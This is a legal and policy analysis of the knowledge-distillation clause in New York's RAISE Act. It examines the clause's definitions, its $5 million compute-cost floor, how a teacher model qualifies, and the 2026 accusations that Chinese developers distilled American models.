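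A court would probably have excluded accidental use of this kind. The distillation clause covered models made by "applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model", which suggests a deliberate process with a particular teacher model. A developer that downloads a page into which a stranger has pasted a chatbot's answer is not doing this. Researchers also usually call training on raw web text "self-supervised", since the text provides its own targets. The case is harder when a developer seeks out web pages because they contain a leading model's answers, since it has then chosen a teacher model, even if it never deals with the company that made the model.

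The U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), addresses intent directly. It covers unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities "to replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model", and lists evidence from which an official could infer that purpose, such as the volume of queries and the coordinated use of several accounts. New York's definition had only the verb "uses" to indicate intent.

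Long chains of training raise another problem. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* gives the example of a developer that uses a GPT model to create training data for a small model that turns PDFs into clean text. The developer runs the small model on many documents and trains a new model on the results. The article asks whether the new model is distilled from GPT. Under New York's definition, it probably isn't, because its immediate teacher is the PDF model, which may well be smaller than the new model, and most of the text came from whoever wrote the documents. But if the PDF model had been passing on GPT's own solutions to problems, a court would have had to decide whether those solutions were still GPT's output.

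### A smaller model

The bill as passed defines "model weight" but gives no measure of a model's size. The usual measure, the number of parameters, would have been enough for many models.

A mixture-of-experts model divides its parameters into groups and uses only a few of the groups for each token, so whether it is larger than another model can depend on whether total or active parameters are counted. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. If R1 were used to train a conventional 70-billion-parameter model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the student would have about a tenth of R1's total parameters but nearly twice as many active ones.

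Total parameters are the more natural reading, since they determine how much memory a model takes up and people normally quote them as its size. The argument for active parameters is that they largely determine how much computation each token needs, and the rest of the frontier-model definition was based on computation. A court would probably have chosen the total. Even then, a company that distils a competitor's model often can't compare the two models' sizes, because the leading American developers generally don't publish the sizes of their best models.

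Distillation does not need a larger teacher either. Thinking Machines set out to teach an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 32-billion-parameter one, but used another 8-billion-parameter model as the teacher because it worked slightly better. Song and Zheng describe self-distillation, in which one copy of a model sees extra information, such as a worked solution, and teaches a copy that does not. They also describe using the difference between two small models to guide the training of a bigger one. None of these students is smaller than its teacher, so none would have met the bill's definition.

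The size requirement suits a laboratory that makes a smaller, cheaper version of its own flagship model, but it is much less suited to Bores's other concern, a newcomer that copies the abilities of a leading developer's model. The clause would not have covered a newcomer that transferred the abilities of a compact leading model to a larger model of its own, though the larger size would not make the copy any safer.

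### Similar or equivalent capabilities

The bill describes a technique that trains a model "with" similar capabilities, and the more natural reading is that the student must actually have them. The blogger thezvi also treats similar capabilities as a requirement in *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill from June 2025. The phrase could instead describe only the aim of distillation. Helen Toner's Senate testimony gives the original aim as a smaller model with "comparable knowledge and capabilities". On that reading, a student that lacked those capabilities would still have counted.

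That reading excludes weak students, but it makes the definition circular, because whether a developer has used distillation then depends on how well the training worked. Two developers could run the same program on the same teacher's answers, one with a 32-billion-parameter student and the other with a 1.5-billion-parameter student, and perhaps only the first would have used distillation as the bill defines it.

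It also means that a developer could not be sure of a model's status until after training, though it can estimate operations and cost beforehand. This would have done limited practical harm, because most of the Act's duties began before deployment rather than before training, and developers normally test a model after training it and before deploying it.

The bigger difficulty was deciding who would compare the models' capabilities, and how. For compute cost, the passed text uses the figure "reasonably assessed by the person doing the training", but it does not say who should assess capabilities. The duty to keep records of tests applied only to frontier models, so if a developer decided its student was too weak to qualify, the Act did not require it to record how it reached that conclusion. If the attorney general disagreed, the state would have had to prove that the models were similar,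 possibly without the developer's test results for the student and with only the access to the teacher that any customer has.

The bill names no benchmark and no margin. "Similar" presumably allows a wider gap than "equivalent", since otherwise the word would be redundant, but it is unclear how much wider. Whether DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student counts as similar to its teacher, R1, depends on the benchmark and margin chosen. R1 was well below New York's compute threshold, so the clause would not actually have applied to the student, but the pair can serve as an example. The table below compares the student's scores, given earlier, with R1's under three possible rules.

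| Possible rule | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 percentage points of the teacher | Similar (7.2 points lower) | Similar (9.4 points lower) |
| At least 90% of the teacher's score | Similar (91%) | Not similar (87%) |
| Within 5 percentage points | Not similar | Not similar |

All three rules are plausible, and each leaves further choices. For example, the student kept 87% of its teacher's GPQA score, but only 80% if one counts just the part above the 25% expected from guessing. An easy test would favour a finding of similarity, because both models would get nearly everything right. A developer that wanted to stay outside the clause would therefore have had an incentive to choose hard tests, and the attorney general to choose easy ones.

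A student may also match its teacher in only one field. Interconnects describes transferring a particular skill, such as mathematics or coding, as one of the two common uses of distillation in the later stages of training. A student that writes code as well as its teacher but knows much less about everything else would probably not have qualified, because the bill compares "capabilities", in the plural, with those of the larger model as a whole. That is an awkward result for a law partly about cyberattacks, since a specialised coding model might be as useful to an attacker as its teacher.

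A court could have avoided this by comparing only the abilities that bear on critical harm. That would have fitted the purpose of the Act, but nothing in the definition limits the comparison to those abilities. It might also have excluded the opposite kind of student, one that matches its teacher in everything except, say, weapons chemistry, because its developer had removed that knowledge. On the ordinary reading, such a student looks similar to its teacher and qualifies.

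The capability requirement could have mattered even for the most obvious candidates. In June 2025, thezvi asked OpenAI's o3-pro how many existing models were distillations that had cost over $5 million. It answered that there were probably none, except possibly Anthropic's Claude Haiku, if its capabilities were close enough. An AI model's guess is weak evidence about Haiku's cost or training, and the text of the bill could not have settled whether Haiku's capabilities were close enough.

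### Fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning

People often mention distillation together with other ways of adapting or shrinking a model. The definition reaches these only where they overlap with it.

| Technique | What the developer does | Distillation in the bill's sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains an existing model further | Only if it uses a larger model or its output, and the result has similar capabilities |
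| Quantisation | Stores each weight with less precision | Not by itself, because it need not involve training |
| Pruning | Removes weights that contribute little | Not by itself, but yes if the developer retrains the remaining network to match the original |

DeepSeek's student models show how fine-tuning and distillation can overlap, since DeepSeek made them by fine-tuning existing models on R1's answers. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records is not distilling. Quantisation can also overlap with distillation, when a developer restores lost accuracy by training the compressed copy to match the original. The copy has a smaller file but the same number of parameters, so whether it is "smaller" again depends on the measure.

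The large-model test probably prevented developers from escaping the Act by pruning or quantising a frontier model instead of distilling it. A compressed copy keeps weights from the original training run, so its developer can reasonably be said to have trained it with more than 10^26 operations. A distilled student has weights from a different run, which is why lawmakers needed a separate clause for it. The passed text does not spell this out. The amended Act is more explicit about later changes to a model, and its operation count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

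### Broad or vague

The best argument for a broad definition is that the techniques and their names change quickly. Sokhansanj traces the meaning of distillation from matching a teacher's probabilities to training on its answers, and then to using the teacher as a judge. The 2026 survey of agent distillation extends the term to "artifacts" and to "harnesses", the software around a model. If legislators had written the 2015 method into law, they would have missed what DeepSeek did ten years later. New York's definition mostly avoids this problem because it describes the relationship between two models and leaves the procedure open. The exception is "supervised", the only word that ties the definition to a kind of training and the one that fits newer methods least well. Legislators could have deleted it and relied on the other three parts of the definition.

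The Center for Data Innovation (2026) supports the federal model-theft bill but objects that its definition of extraction is too broad, because it relies heavily on violations of companies' terms of service. The federal definition does not require supervised learning, a smaller student or similar capabilities, so it could cover a teacher used as a judge or a student that copies only coding ability. It covers only unauthorised extraction, which excludes a company that distils its own model. New York wanted to include such companies, so it had to limit its definition in another way.

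Critics called the Act vague, but seldom because of its definition of knowledge distillation. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who called the Act "overly broad/unclear in some of its key definitions" but didn't name those definitions in that remark. A LawAI commentary reports that a critic complained about the words "appropriate", "unreasonable" and "safety protocol". Eden attacked the distillation provision, but because it might burden start-ups.

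The charge is stronger against "similar or equivalent capabilities" than against the rest of the sentence. Vague standards are common in law, and courts make them more precise one case at a time. But this bill affects only a handful of companies and only the attorney general can sue, so there may be no cases for years. The legislature could have let a state agency publish a list of tests, or applied the "reasonably assessed" standard it already used for compute cost to capabilities as well. A reasonableness standard would not have specified how similar the capabilities must be, but it would have let a developer protect itself by making an honest comparison before release.

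## The five-million-dollar floor and how it was to be calculated

A student model that met the definition of knowledge distillation still fell outside the clause if its compute cost was $5 million or less. This floor was a late addition. In the March text, a model distilled from a very large one was a frontier model regardless of its cost, and the $5 million figure appeared instead in the definition of a large developer.

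### How the figure moved

The Senate sponsors amended their bill twice within a week in June 2025, and the figure moved the second time.

| Senate print | When a distilled model counted | Where the $5 million figure was | What compute cost covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| S6953, 27 March | At any cost | "Large developer" | Compute "used in training a model" |
| S6953-A, 3 June | At any cost | "Large developer" | Compute "used in training a model" |
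| S6953-B, 9 June | Only above $5 million | Distillation clause | Compute "used in the final training run" |

The middle row comes from the New York State Legislature's copy of print A, which still has no floor for distilled models. The Assembly issued a matching print, A6453-B, also on 9 June, according to the Assembly bill's history on Open States (2025). Both houses passed the bill three days later.

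Print B does not explain the change. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025), written in the week of the vote, describes the floor but gives no reason for it, though it does give reasons for other amendments. It connects the removal of yearly outside audits with concerns about their cost and effectiveness, and it reports Bores's view that state labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did.

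The five-million-dollar floor benefited large developers. It was probably not added to spare start-ups, which had little to gain from it because the $100 million threshold for developers already protected them in the March text. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he had chosen that threshold with start-ups in mind, after earlier AI bills met objections because they would have affected many of them.

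The AI Alliance (2025), which speaks for open-source AI developers, wrote to the legislature's leaders on 10 June, the day after print B. It objected, among other things, to developers facing "obligations that apply because they build AI derived from frontier models", which it feared would lead the big developers to restrict their open releases. The letter doesn't mention that print B had just lifted those obligations for the cheapest distilled models.

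### The hedge fund and the intern

A reader of Zvi's *RTFB the RAISE Act* gave an example of why the floor mattered. In it, a hedge fund has spent $100 million training specialised models, at least one of which cost $5 million. Separately, an intern at the fund spends a couple of hundred dollars distilling Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model from Meta. The reader, who had been looking at a version of the Act without the floor, thought that the Act would then apply to the fund.

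The fund would not have been a large developer under the New York State Senate's March print, even if the intern's student were a frontier model. The student would be one if Behemoth passed the large-model test and the student had similar capabilities, which a couple of hundred dollars would be unlikely to buy. But a company was a large developer only if at least one of its frontier models had cost more than $5 million and it had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total. The student would be the fund's only frontier model, and it cost a couple of hundred dollars. The fund's specialised models don't count towards either figure, because they are neither above 10^26 operations nor distilled from a model that is.

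A separate provision in the March text, for companies planning a model that would make them large developers, confirms this by referring to $5 million "on one frontier model" and $100 million "in aggregate in training frontier models". Still, the mistake is easy to make. Labenz described the definition to Bores as $100 million spent on training models, with at least $5 million on one of them, and Bores answered without correcting him. The example would work if the fund had also distilled its expensive specialised models from Behemoth, but the passed text would generally have covered the fund then too.

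The floor did matter to a company that was already a large developer. Suppose an AI laboratory has trained a frontier model for $150 million, and an intern there makes the same cheap student. Under the March text, the laboratory would have needed a safety and security protocol before deploying the student, and "deploy" included using it internally for anything beyond development and testing. Under the passed text, the student is not a frontier model, so the laboratory has no duties regarding it. This exemption is sensible for experiments, which laboratories run in great numbers, but it also covers any student sold to the public that cost $5 million or less in compute.

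### What compute cost measured

The developer would calculate compute cost by multiplying the computing used in the model's final training run by the average published market price of cloud computing in the United States when training began. The result could be very different from what the developer had paid. A company that owned its chips, or rented them at a discount, would still use the market price.

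The word "published" first appeared in print A. It excludes prices in private contracts, which the attorney general could not easily see. Because large customers tend to negotiate discounts, this exclusion probably raises the calculated cost. Cloud companies publish several prices for the same chip, depending on how long the customer commits to renting it, and the definition doesn't specify which to include in the average. Some chips have no American price. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, so anyone pricing that run by New York's method would have to use the price of a similar chip.

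Print B also added the words "final training run". Developers usually try out ideas on small models first, and they sometimes abandon a large run partway through. Under the earlier wording, the attorney general could have argued that the compute used to train a model included abandoned attempts at it. The new wording excludes those attempts. The sponsors narrowed the bill's coverage of distilled models twice in the same print, by adding a floor and by reducing the spending that counted towards it. The new wording also affected the $100 million figure in the large-model test, which uses the same term.

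The word "final" is hard to apply literally because training now has several stages. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 lists 2.664 million GPU-hours for the main training (a GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour), 119,000 for extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 for post-training. If the final run were only the last stage, V3's compute cost would be $10,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A court would almost certainly have rejected this reading, since it would also have put most giant models' compute costs below $100 million. "Final" more plausibly refers to the successful attempt, including all its stages, as opposed to the failed ones.

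Several other expenses of making a student are missing from the calculation or hard to place in it.

| Expense | Part of the student's compute cost? |
|---|---|
| Training the teacher | No, because the clause refers to the cost of the distilled model |
| Generating the teacher's answers in advance | Probably not, because this happens before the student's training run |
| Running the teacher during on-policy distillation | Arguably yes, because the teacher works as part of the run |
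| Fees for access to a competitor's model | Probably not, because they pay for answers and not for computing |

Omitting the teacher's answers could leave most of the computing needed for the distillation out of the calculation. Generating a token takes about two operations for each active parameter, while training on one takes about six. If a teacher with a trillion active parameters writes the training text for a student with 32 billion, generating the text takes about ten times as many operations as training the student on it once. A developer that discards poor answers has to generate more text than the student trains on, which adds further operations.

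### What five million dollars buys

At an illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys 2 million GPU-hours, or 7.2 billion seconds of one chip's time. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training would complete about 2.9 × 10^24 operations in that time, roughly a thirty-fifth of New York's 10^26 threshold. Reaching 10^26 would cost about $174 million.

The assumed speed is realistic for the chips of the period. By the estimate given earlier, DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and DeepSeek reported 2.788 million GPU-hours for all stages of training. That is about 3.3 × 10^14 operations a second per GPU.

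V3's estimated cost is close enough to the floor to make it a useful example, although it was not distilled from a model that passed the large-model test. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour and estimated the cost at $5.576 million. Much like New York's definition, that figure leaves out earlier research and trial runs. V3 passes $5 million only if the price is above about $1.79 an hour. At $1.75 it would cost $4.9 million, and at $2.50 about $7 million. For a model of this size, whether the Act applied could depend on which published prices were used.

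At the illustrative price, the floor is low enough to include many student models trained from scratch. The table uses the three earlier estimates to show the cost of the compute a student needs to match a model trained with 10^26 operations.

| Assumed saving from distillation | Operations needed | Compute cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 4 × 10^25 | $69 million |
| 10 times | 10^25 | $17 million |
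| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | $3.5 million |

Only the most optimistic estimate puts the cost of a student model below the $5 million floor. A developer would have to cut costs by a factor of about 35 to match such a model for $5 million. If students were always trained from scratch, $5 million would have been a reasonable threshold for separating serious copies from experiments.

### The whole student or only the distillation

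Most developers, however, start from an existing model and train it relatively briefly on a teacher's answers. The cost of such a student depends on whether the calculation includes the cost of training the existing model.

The two answers are far apart for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student. Training the Qwen model it started from took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $6.1 million at the illustrative price. DeepSeek then trained it on about 800,000 examples. If each was 10,000 tokens long, a generous assumption, one pass through them would take about 1.5 × 10^21 operations and cost less than $3,000. The student is therefore above the floor if the Qwen model's cost counts, but if only DeepSeek's own training counts, it would be below the floor even after more than a thousand passes. The Qwen3 experiment with on-policy distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours, which would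 cost $4,500, a similar figure that doesn't depend on a guess about length.

On MultiState's narrower reading, a model qualifies if its developer distils a frontier model and "spends at least $5 million to do so". The New York State Senate's final print fits that reading less well, because it sets the floor by "the compute cost for such model", and compute cost covers a model's final training run, not just one technique used within it. A developer that trains its own student from scratch and distils into it at the end should therefore count the cost of the whole run.

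The wording gives much less support for counting the underlying model's training cost when another company trained that model. Alibaba paid for the run that produced the Qwen model, and DeepSeek's own run started from that model. The definition refers to a "cost incurred" and an assessment by "the person doing the training", so the natural conclusion is that DeepSeek would count only the few thousand dollars it spent itself. The attorney general could reply that the student contains the results of both runs and that its abilities depend on both, but would have to stretch "final training run" to include one that another company had finished months earlier.

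The floor's most serious weakness is probably that it could have missed the newcomers Bores wanted to cover. Most of them would start from someone else's open model, and on the more natural reading, such a company's costs could be a thousandth of the $5 million floor. The floor would mostly have covered companies that train their own student models from scratch, which need far more money and are more likely to be established laboratories.

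The bill also gives no rule for combining the costs of several rounds of distillation. Suppose a developer spends $3 million distilling one set of abilities into its student and, after a pause, another $3 million on a second set. If the rounds form a single run, the student costs $6 million and passes the floor. If the second round is a separate run, the final run costs only $3 million. A court would probably have combined rounds that the developer had planned together, especially if it had split them to avoid the Act, but a new round of training for a model already on sale looks more like a separate run.

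### The developer's own estimate

The calculation was to be "reasonably assessed by the person doing the training". Zvi called the definition "as clear and generous as one could hope", and for a developer far above or below the floor it probably was. Such a company knows its GPU-hours, can look up prices, and doesn't risk a penalty just because the attorney general would have chosen a slightly different average. For a model like V3, whose cost could fall on either side of the floor, the definition would have let the developer pick whichever defensible price kept it below $5 million.

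In the March text, large developers had to report the total compute cost of their frontier models to the attorney general every year. The maximum fine was 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for a later one. By print A, the reporting requirement was gone, and fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million had replaced the percentages. A company that had spent $200 million would have faced the same maximums under the March text.

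Dropping the percentages removed one reason to understate costs, since a lower total would have meant a lower maximum fine. But without the report, the attorney general would not routinely see any figures. The March rule would have shown the spending of the companies most likely to be distilling their own frontier models, though it would have missed any company that wrongly thought it was too small to be a large developer and so did not file. Under the passed text, the attorney general would have had to suspect that a student model cost more than $5 million before asking for the actual figure.

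### When computing gets cheaper

The bill fixed the floor in dollars and did not provide for adjusting it. As computing gets cheaper, the same $5 million pays for a larger training run. The table shows this effect using different illustrative figures.

| Price per GPU-hour | Useful operations a second | Operations for $5 million | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 4 × 10^14 | 1.4 × 10^24 | $347 million |
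| $2.50 | 4 × 10^14 | 2.9 × 10^24 | $174 million |
| $1.25 | 4 × 10^14 | 5.8 × 10^24 | $87 million |
| $2.50 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^25 | $43 million |

The first row shows that rental prices can also rise when chips are scarce. In the last two rows, 10^26 operations cost less than $100 million, so a model trained with exactly that many would not meet the large-model test. Another reader of Zvi's post noticed that a model had to meet both parts of the test, so one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of $99 million would be exempt. The reader thought this loophole would become easier to use as hardware became cheaper.

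For distilled models, the effect depends on when the student is trained. Suppose teacher and student start training at the same compute prices. The teacher must cost more than $100 million to count, so a student that uses a tenth of the teacher's compute must cost more than $10 million, twice the floor. This holds however cheap computing becomes, because both models' costs fall together.

But students are often trained later than their teachers, and the definition uses computing prices from the start of each model's own training. Suppose a laboratory trains a teacher with 10^26 operations when that costs $174 million, and over the next few years the cost of computing falls to a quarter of what it was. The teacher still counts as a frontier model because its compute cost is based on the earlier price. A student that needs a tenth of the teacher's operations would have cost $17 million at first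 but now costs $4.3 million, which is below the $5 million floor. A newcomer could therefore avoid the clause by waiting, without finding a more efficient way to distil.

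## Whose model is the teacher, and whether it qualifies

The distillation clause, including its $5 million floor, applied the same way regardless of who had trained or owned the teacher and whether the owner had agreed to the distillation. Its only condition on the teacher was the large-model test, which required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million.

### Owners, licensees and rivals

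A company that distils a large model may own it, hold a licence to it, have downloaded its weights, or be a rival using it in breach of the owner's terms.

| Who makes the student | Has the teacher's owner agreed? | What the student's developer can learn about the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's owner | Yes | Everything, including operations, cost and test results |
| A licensee | Yes, within the terms of the licence | Whatever the contract provides for |
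| A user of an open-weight model | Usually, through a public licence | The weights, and anything the owner has published about the training |
| A rival that breaks the terms of service | No | The teacher's answers, and anything the owner has published |

All four students would have been frontier models if they met the clause's other requirements, though that alone would not have given their developers any duties.

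The AI industry distinguishes between authorised and adversarial distillation, but the clause did not. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body that leading developers founded, calls distillation authorised if it happens within one company or under a permissive licence for an open model. Adversarial distillation often involves covert access and a breach of the owner's terms. Toner told senators that academics commonly distil the major companies' models, and that people largely accept this unless the researchers are trying to build a commercial competitor. The clause would have classified a university's student model and a rival company's in the same way if both were trained on the same answers from the same teacher, even though the first could be permitted and the second forbidden.

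Under another provision of the New York State Senate's final print, a large developer that transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model also passed its duties to the buyer. An ordinary licence does not transfer all those rights, so a licensee would not have become responsible for the teacher. The drafters had evidently thought about who holds the rights to a model, which makes it harder to argue that they left ownership out of the distillation clause by accident.

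### Whether ownership should have mattered

A student model's capabilities do not depend on its developer's contracts, so one that can help someone make a pathogen is equally dangerous whether the developer paid for the teacher's answers or took them. OpenAI, which objects to unauthorised copying, told members of Congress that safeguards are often lost when a developer copies capabilities through distillation, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. Because this claim is about the student, it supports safety duties for the student's developer at least as well as it supports punishing the copying.

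A consent test would also have caused problems, whichever students it covered. If the clause had covered only authorised students, a company could have escaped it by breaking the teacher's terms of service. Covering only unauthorised ones would have left out the large laboratories' own students, which Bores wanted to include, and would have required the attorney general to prove a breach of a private contract. The teacher's owner could also have changed a student's status under state law by rewriting its terms.

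The main counterargument is that a rival lacks the teacher's test results, whereas a laboratory that distils its own model has them and so knows which dangerous abilities to look for in the student. The passed text would have helped the rival only a little, because it did not require large developers to publish their test records. The disadvantage is real, but it hardly justifies an exemption, since a developer that knows less about its model has more reason to test it. The objection is stronger when applied to coverage, because a rival might have had no way to find out whether its student was a frontier model.

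### Proving that a teacher qualifies

Developers rarely publish how many computing operations they used to train their leading models or how much the training cost. Toner testified that companies share information about the pace of AI progress at their own discretion and in whatever form is convenient. She put the cost of creating a leading model at "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars", a range that includes amounts below and above New York's $100 million threshold.

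The definition of compute cost made it harder for anyone who used another company's model as a teacher to tell whether it qualified. Under that definition, whoever trained a model assessed its cost, so the teacher's developer made the estimate for the teacher. A company's student model could therefore have been a frontier model because of an estimate that a competitor had made and never published.

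Outsiders can estimate a teacher's training compute and cost, but the uncertainties in their inputs multiply. Suppose a rival believes that a teacher uses 100 billion to 400 billion parameters per token and was trained on 40 trillion to 80 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took 2.4 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 operations. At the illustrative price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, that would cost $42 million to $334 million. The teacher could be well below both thresholds or well above them.

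Open-weight teachers are easier to assess, because anyone can count their parameters and some developers also publish the number of training tokens. According to CyberScoop, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI describes its Kimi K3 as an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Estimating its training compute would also require the number of training tokens and the number of parameters active per token.

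A safety protocol published under the Act would have suggested that the teacher was a frontier model. It would not have shown whether the teacher was itself a distilled model that met only paragraph (b), in which case its students would not have counted. A company might also have written one protocol for several models.

The clause contained no "knew or should have known" standard. A student was a frontier model if its teacher passed the large-model test, even if the student's developer had good reason to think the teacher did not. The "reasonably assessed" standard protected honest mistakes about a developer's own costs, but not guesses about somebody else's. Elsewhere, the passed text prohibited "knowingly" making false statements, and the deadline for reporting a safety incident began when the developer learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had occurred. Because those provisions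 referred to knowledge and the clause did not, a court would probably have concluded that ignorance was no defence to coverage. Ignorance might still have reduced the fine, since the amount depended on how severe the violation was.

A lack of information would also have hindered enforcement. The attorney general would have had to prove how many operations the teacher took to train and what they cost. The Act gave the state access to large developers' protocols but did not require them to report either figure. An American owner that wanted action against a copy of its model might have supplied the figures willingly. A foreign owner, or one that had licensed the teacher to the student's developer, would have had less reason to help.

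Adding a knowledge standard would have protected developers who made reasonable guesses, but it would also have rewarded those who avoided asking. It would have been better to make large developers publish the names of their models that met the large-model test. Competitors would have learned only that each model was above two thresholds already written into the law.

### Several teachers, or unknown ones

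A developer can train a student on answers from many models. Anthropic said in its February 2026 statement that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own platforms, which suggests that the accused developers may have used more than one American model as a teacher.

Suppose model A, which passes the large-model test, generated 20% of a student's training text, and model B, which does not pass, generated the other 80%. The clause set no minimum share, so on a literal reading A's 20% would be enough if the student was smaller than A and had similar capabilities. But the clause also required distillation from A to have "produced" the student. The student's developer could argue that its abilities came from B or from its own training, and that it would have been much the same without A's answers.

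That argument would be hard to settle. The direct test is to train the student twice, with and without A's answers, but few developers would do that when each run costs more than $5 million. Toner told the senators that distillation can only be part of a larger training process, and that it was not clear from public information how much it had contributed to Chinese progress. A court would have struggled to decide this for a single model if experts can't tell for a whole industry.

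The training compute of several teachers could not be added together to pass the large-model test, because the clause required "a frontier model" and the test applied to one model at a time. If a student learned from two models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations each, neither teacher would pass, even though their combined training used 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

A student model's developer may also not know which models were its teachers. Leading American laboratories buy training data from outside companies, and Toner named Mercor as a major supplier. The data could include text written by an AI model that the buyer cannot identify. As the discussion of web text suggested, "applying" distillation to a frontier model implies a deliberate choice of teacher. On that reading, the buyer is probably outside the clause, and so is the supplier, which chose the teacher but did not train a model. If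 the buyer had ordered answers from a particular leading model, however, it would have chosen the teacher itself and used the supplier only to carry out that choice.

### Students of students

Paragraph (b) covered a model distilled from a frontier model "as defined in paragraph (a)". Those words limited the clause to one generation, because a model that qualified only under paragraph (b) could not count as a teacher. The chain below uses the same illustrative price as before and assumes that each student is trained from scratch and keeps most of its teacher's abilities.

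| Model | Teacher | Operations | Compute cost | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 3 × 10^26 | $520 million | Yes, under paragraph (a) |
| B | A | 2 × 10^25 | $35 million | Yes, under paragraph (b) |
| C | B | 5 × 10^24 | $8.7 million | No |

Model C costs more than $5 million and its teacher, B, is a frontier model. But the teacher must be a frontier model under paragraph (a), and B used too few operations to meet that definition. C is therefore outside the Act, even if it is as capable as A.

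The attorney general could have argued that C's developer had distilled A indirectly, through B. The reference to paragraph (a) makes this argument hard to make, because the reference would have had almost no purpose if every later student counted as a student of the original teacher. If C's developer had also used A's own answers, for example by reusing the dataset A had generated for B, C would have been a direct student of A. Two third-generation models with the same abilities could therefore have had different legal status because only one was trained on A's answers.

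One reason for stopping after one generation is that a clause that applied to every generation could have covered models that were no longer close to the frontier. Suppose each student scores 90% as well as its teacher on some test. Each is arguably similar to the model before it, but the fourth model in the chain would score only 73% as well as the first. It would have been better to compare each student with the original teacher, which would have left out weak descendants and kept strong ones.

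Long chains are also common. DeepSeek's V3, R1 and R1's students, described earlier, are one example. Going by the published figures, none of them came near 10^26 operations, but a laboratory using the same approach at a larger scale could have produced several capable models that the clause did not cover. Its most capable small model might have been exempt only because the laboratory had put an intermediate model between it and the flagship.

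### What the teacher's developer had to do

Section 1420(12)(c) of the passed text also required a large developer's protocol to describe how the developer would test whether a frontier model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. The developer then had to implement the protocol. Since distilled models could be frontier models, these requirements would have made companies consider what others might do with their models' answers.

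The developer could have done this by distilling the model itself and measuring what the student learned. The chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues, described earlier, is close to such a test. But the phrase "another frontier model" carried over the limits of the distillation clause, so a dangerous student that cost $4 million was not a frontier model, and neither was a student of a student. A careful developer would have tested for such students anyway, and the same provision's separate reference to "misuse" may have required it to.

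Laboratories that kept an "incognito" teacher for internal use, as Pistillo and Villalobos had feared, may also have had to write a protocol for it. Using a frontier model internally counted as deploying it, except when the use was for "training or developing the frontier model". A laboratory that uses a teacher to train a student is developing the student, not the teacher. The exception for testing, by contrast, expressly covered "evaluating the frontier model or other frontier models". This difference suggests that using a secret teacher to make a product counted as deploying the teacher. A laboratory would have replied that making new models is plainly "development", and a court might have agreed, but the wording weighs against that reading.

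Consent did matter in the rules on safety incidents. "Unauthorized use of a frontier model" was reportable if it provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A large campaign to copy a model's dangerous abilities could have qualified. The report needed only the date, the reasons the incident qualified and a short description, so it would not have established the teacher's operations or cost. But the state could have learned from it which student to look at.

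The teacher's developer might also have faced questions about its responsibility if somebody used a copy to cause a disaster. The bill as passed excluded harm by an "intervening human actor" unless the developer's own activities were a substantial factor and the harm was foreseeable and reasonably preventable. After 2026, a leading American developer would have had difficulty calling unauthorised distillation unforeseeable. The dispute would have been about how much the teacher had contributed and whether better security would have stopped the copying.

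### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on China on 12 February 2026, about six weeks before Hochul signed the replacement text. In the memo, it accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). On 23 February, Anthropic publicly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It said this violated its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

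More than 13 million of those exchanges came from MiniMax and 3.4 million from Moonshot. DeepSeek, the company that had prompted New York's clause, accounted for about 150,000, roughly 1%. Anthropic attributed each campaign to a company "with high confidence", based on technical records and, in some cases, information from other companies. This is serious evidence of a breach of terms, although it comes from the injured party. It would not have been enough to apply New York's clause, because Anthropic's statement omits the number of operations and the cost of training Claude, and does not measure how capable the resulting student models were.

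Toner, who was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April. She said there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that this was unlikely to be the main reason for their progress. She called the breach of terms a contractual violation, and said distillation could also count as improper acquisition of trade secrets to the extent that it let a company recreate a competitor's training data. She warned that companies must not use concerns about intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks. That warning matters for identifying qualifying teachers because companies keep the operations and cost of their training runs private.

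The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how hard it can be to identify the teacher. Moonshot released the model on 16 July. CyberScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, soon said Moonshot had distilled it from Anthropic's Fable but gave no details of how the government knew. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had pointed to the lack of evidence and some had credited Moonshot's technical innovations.

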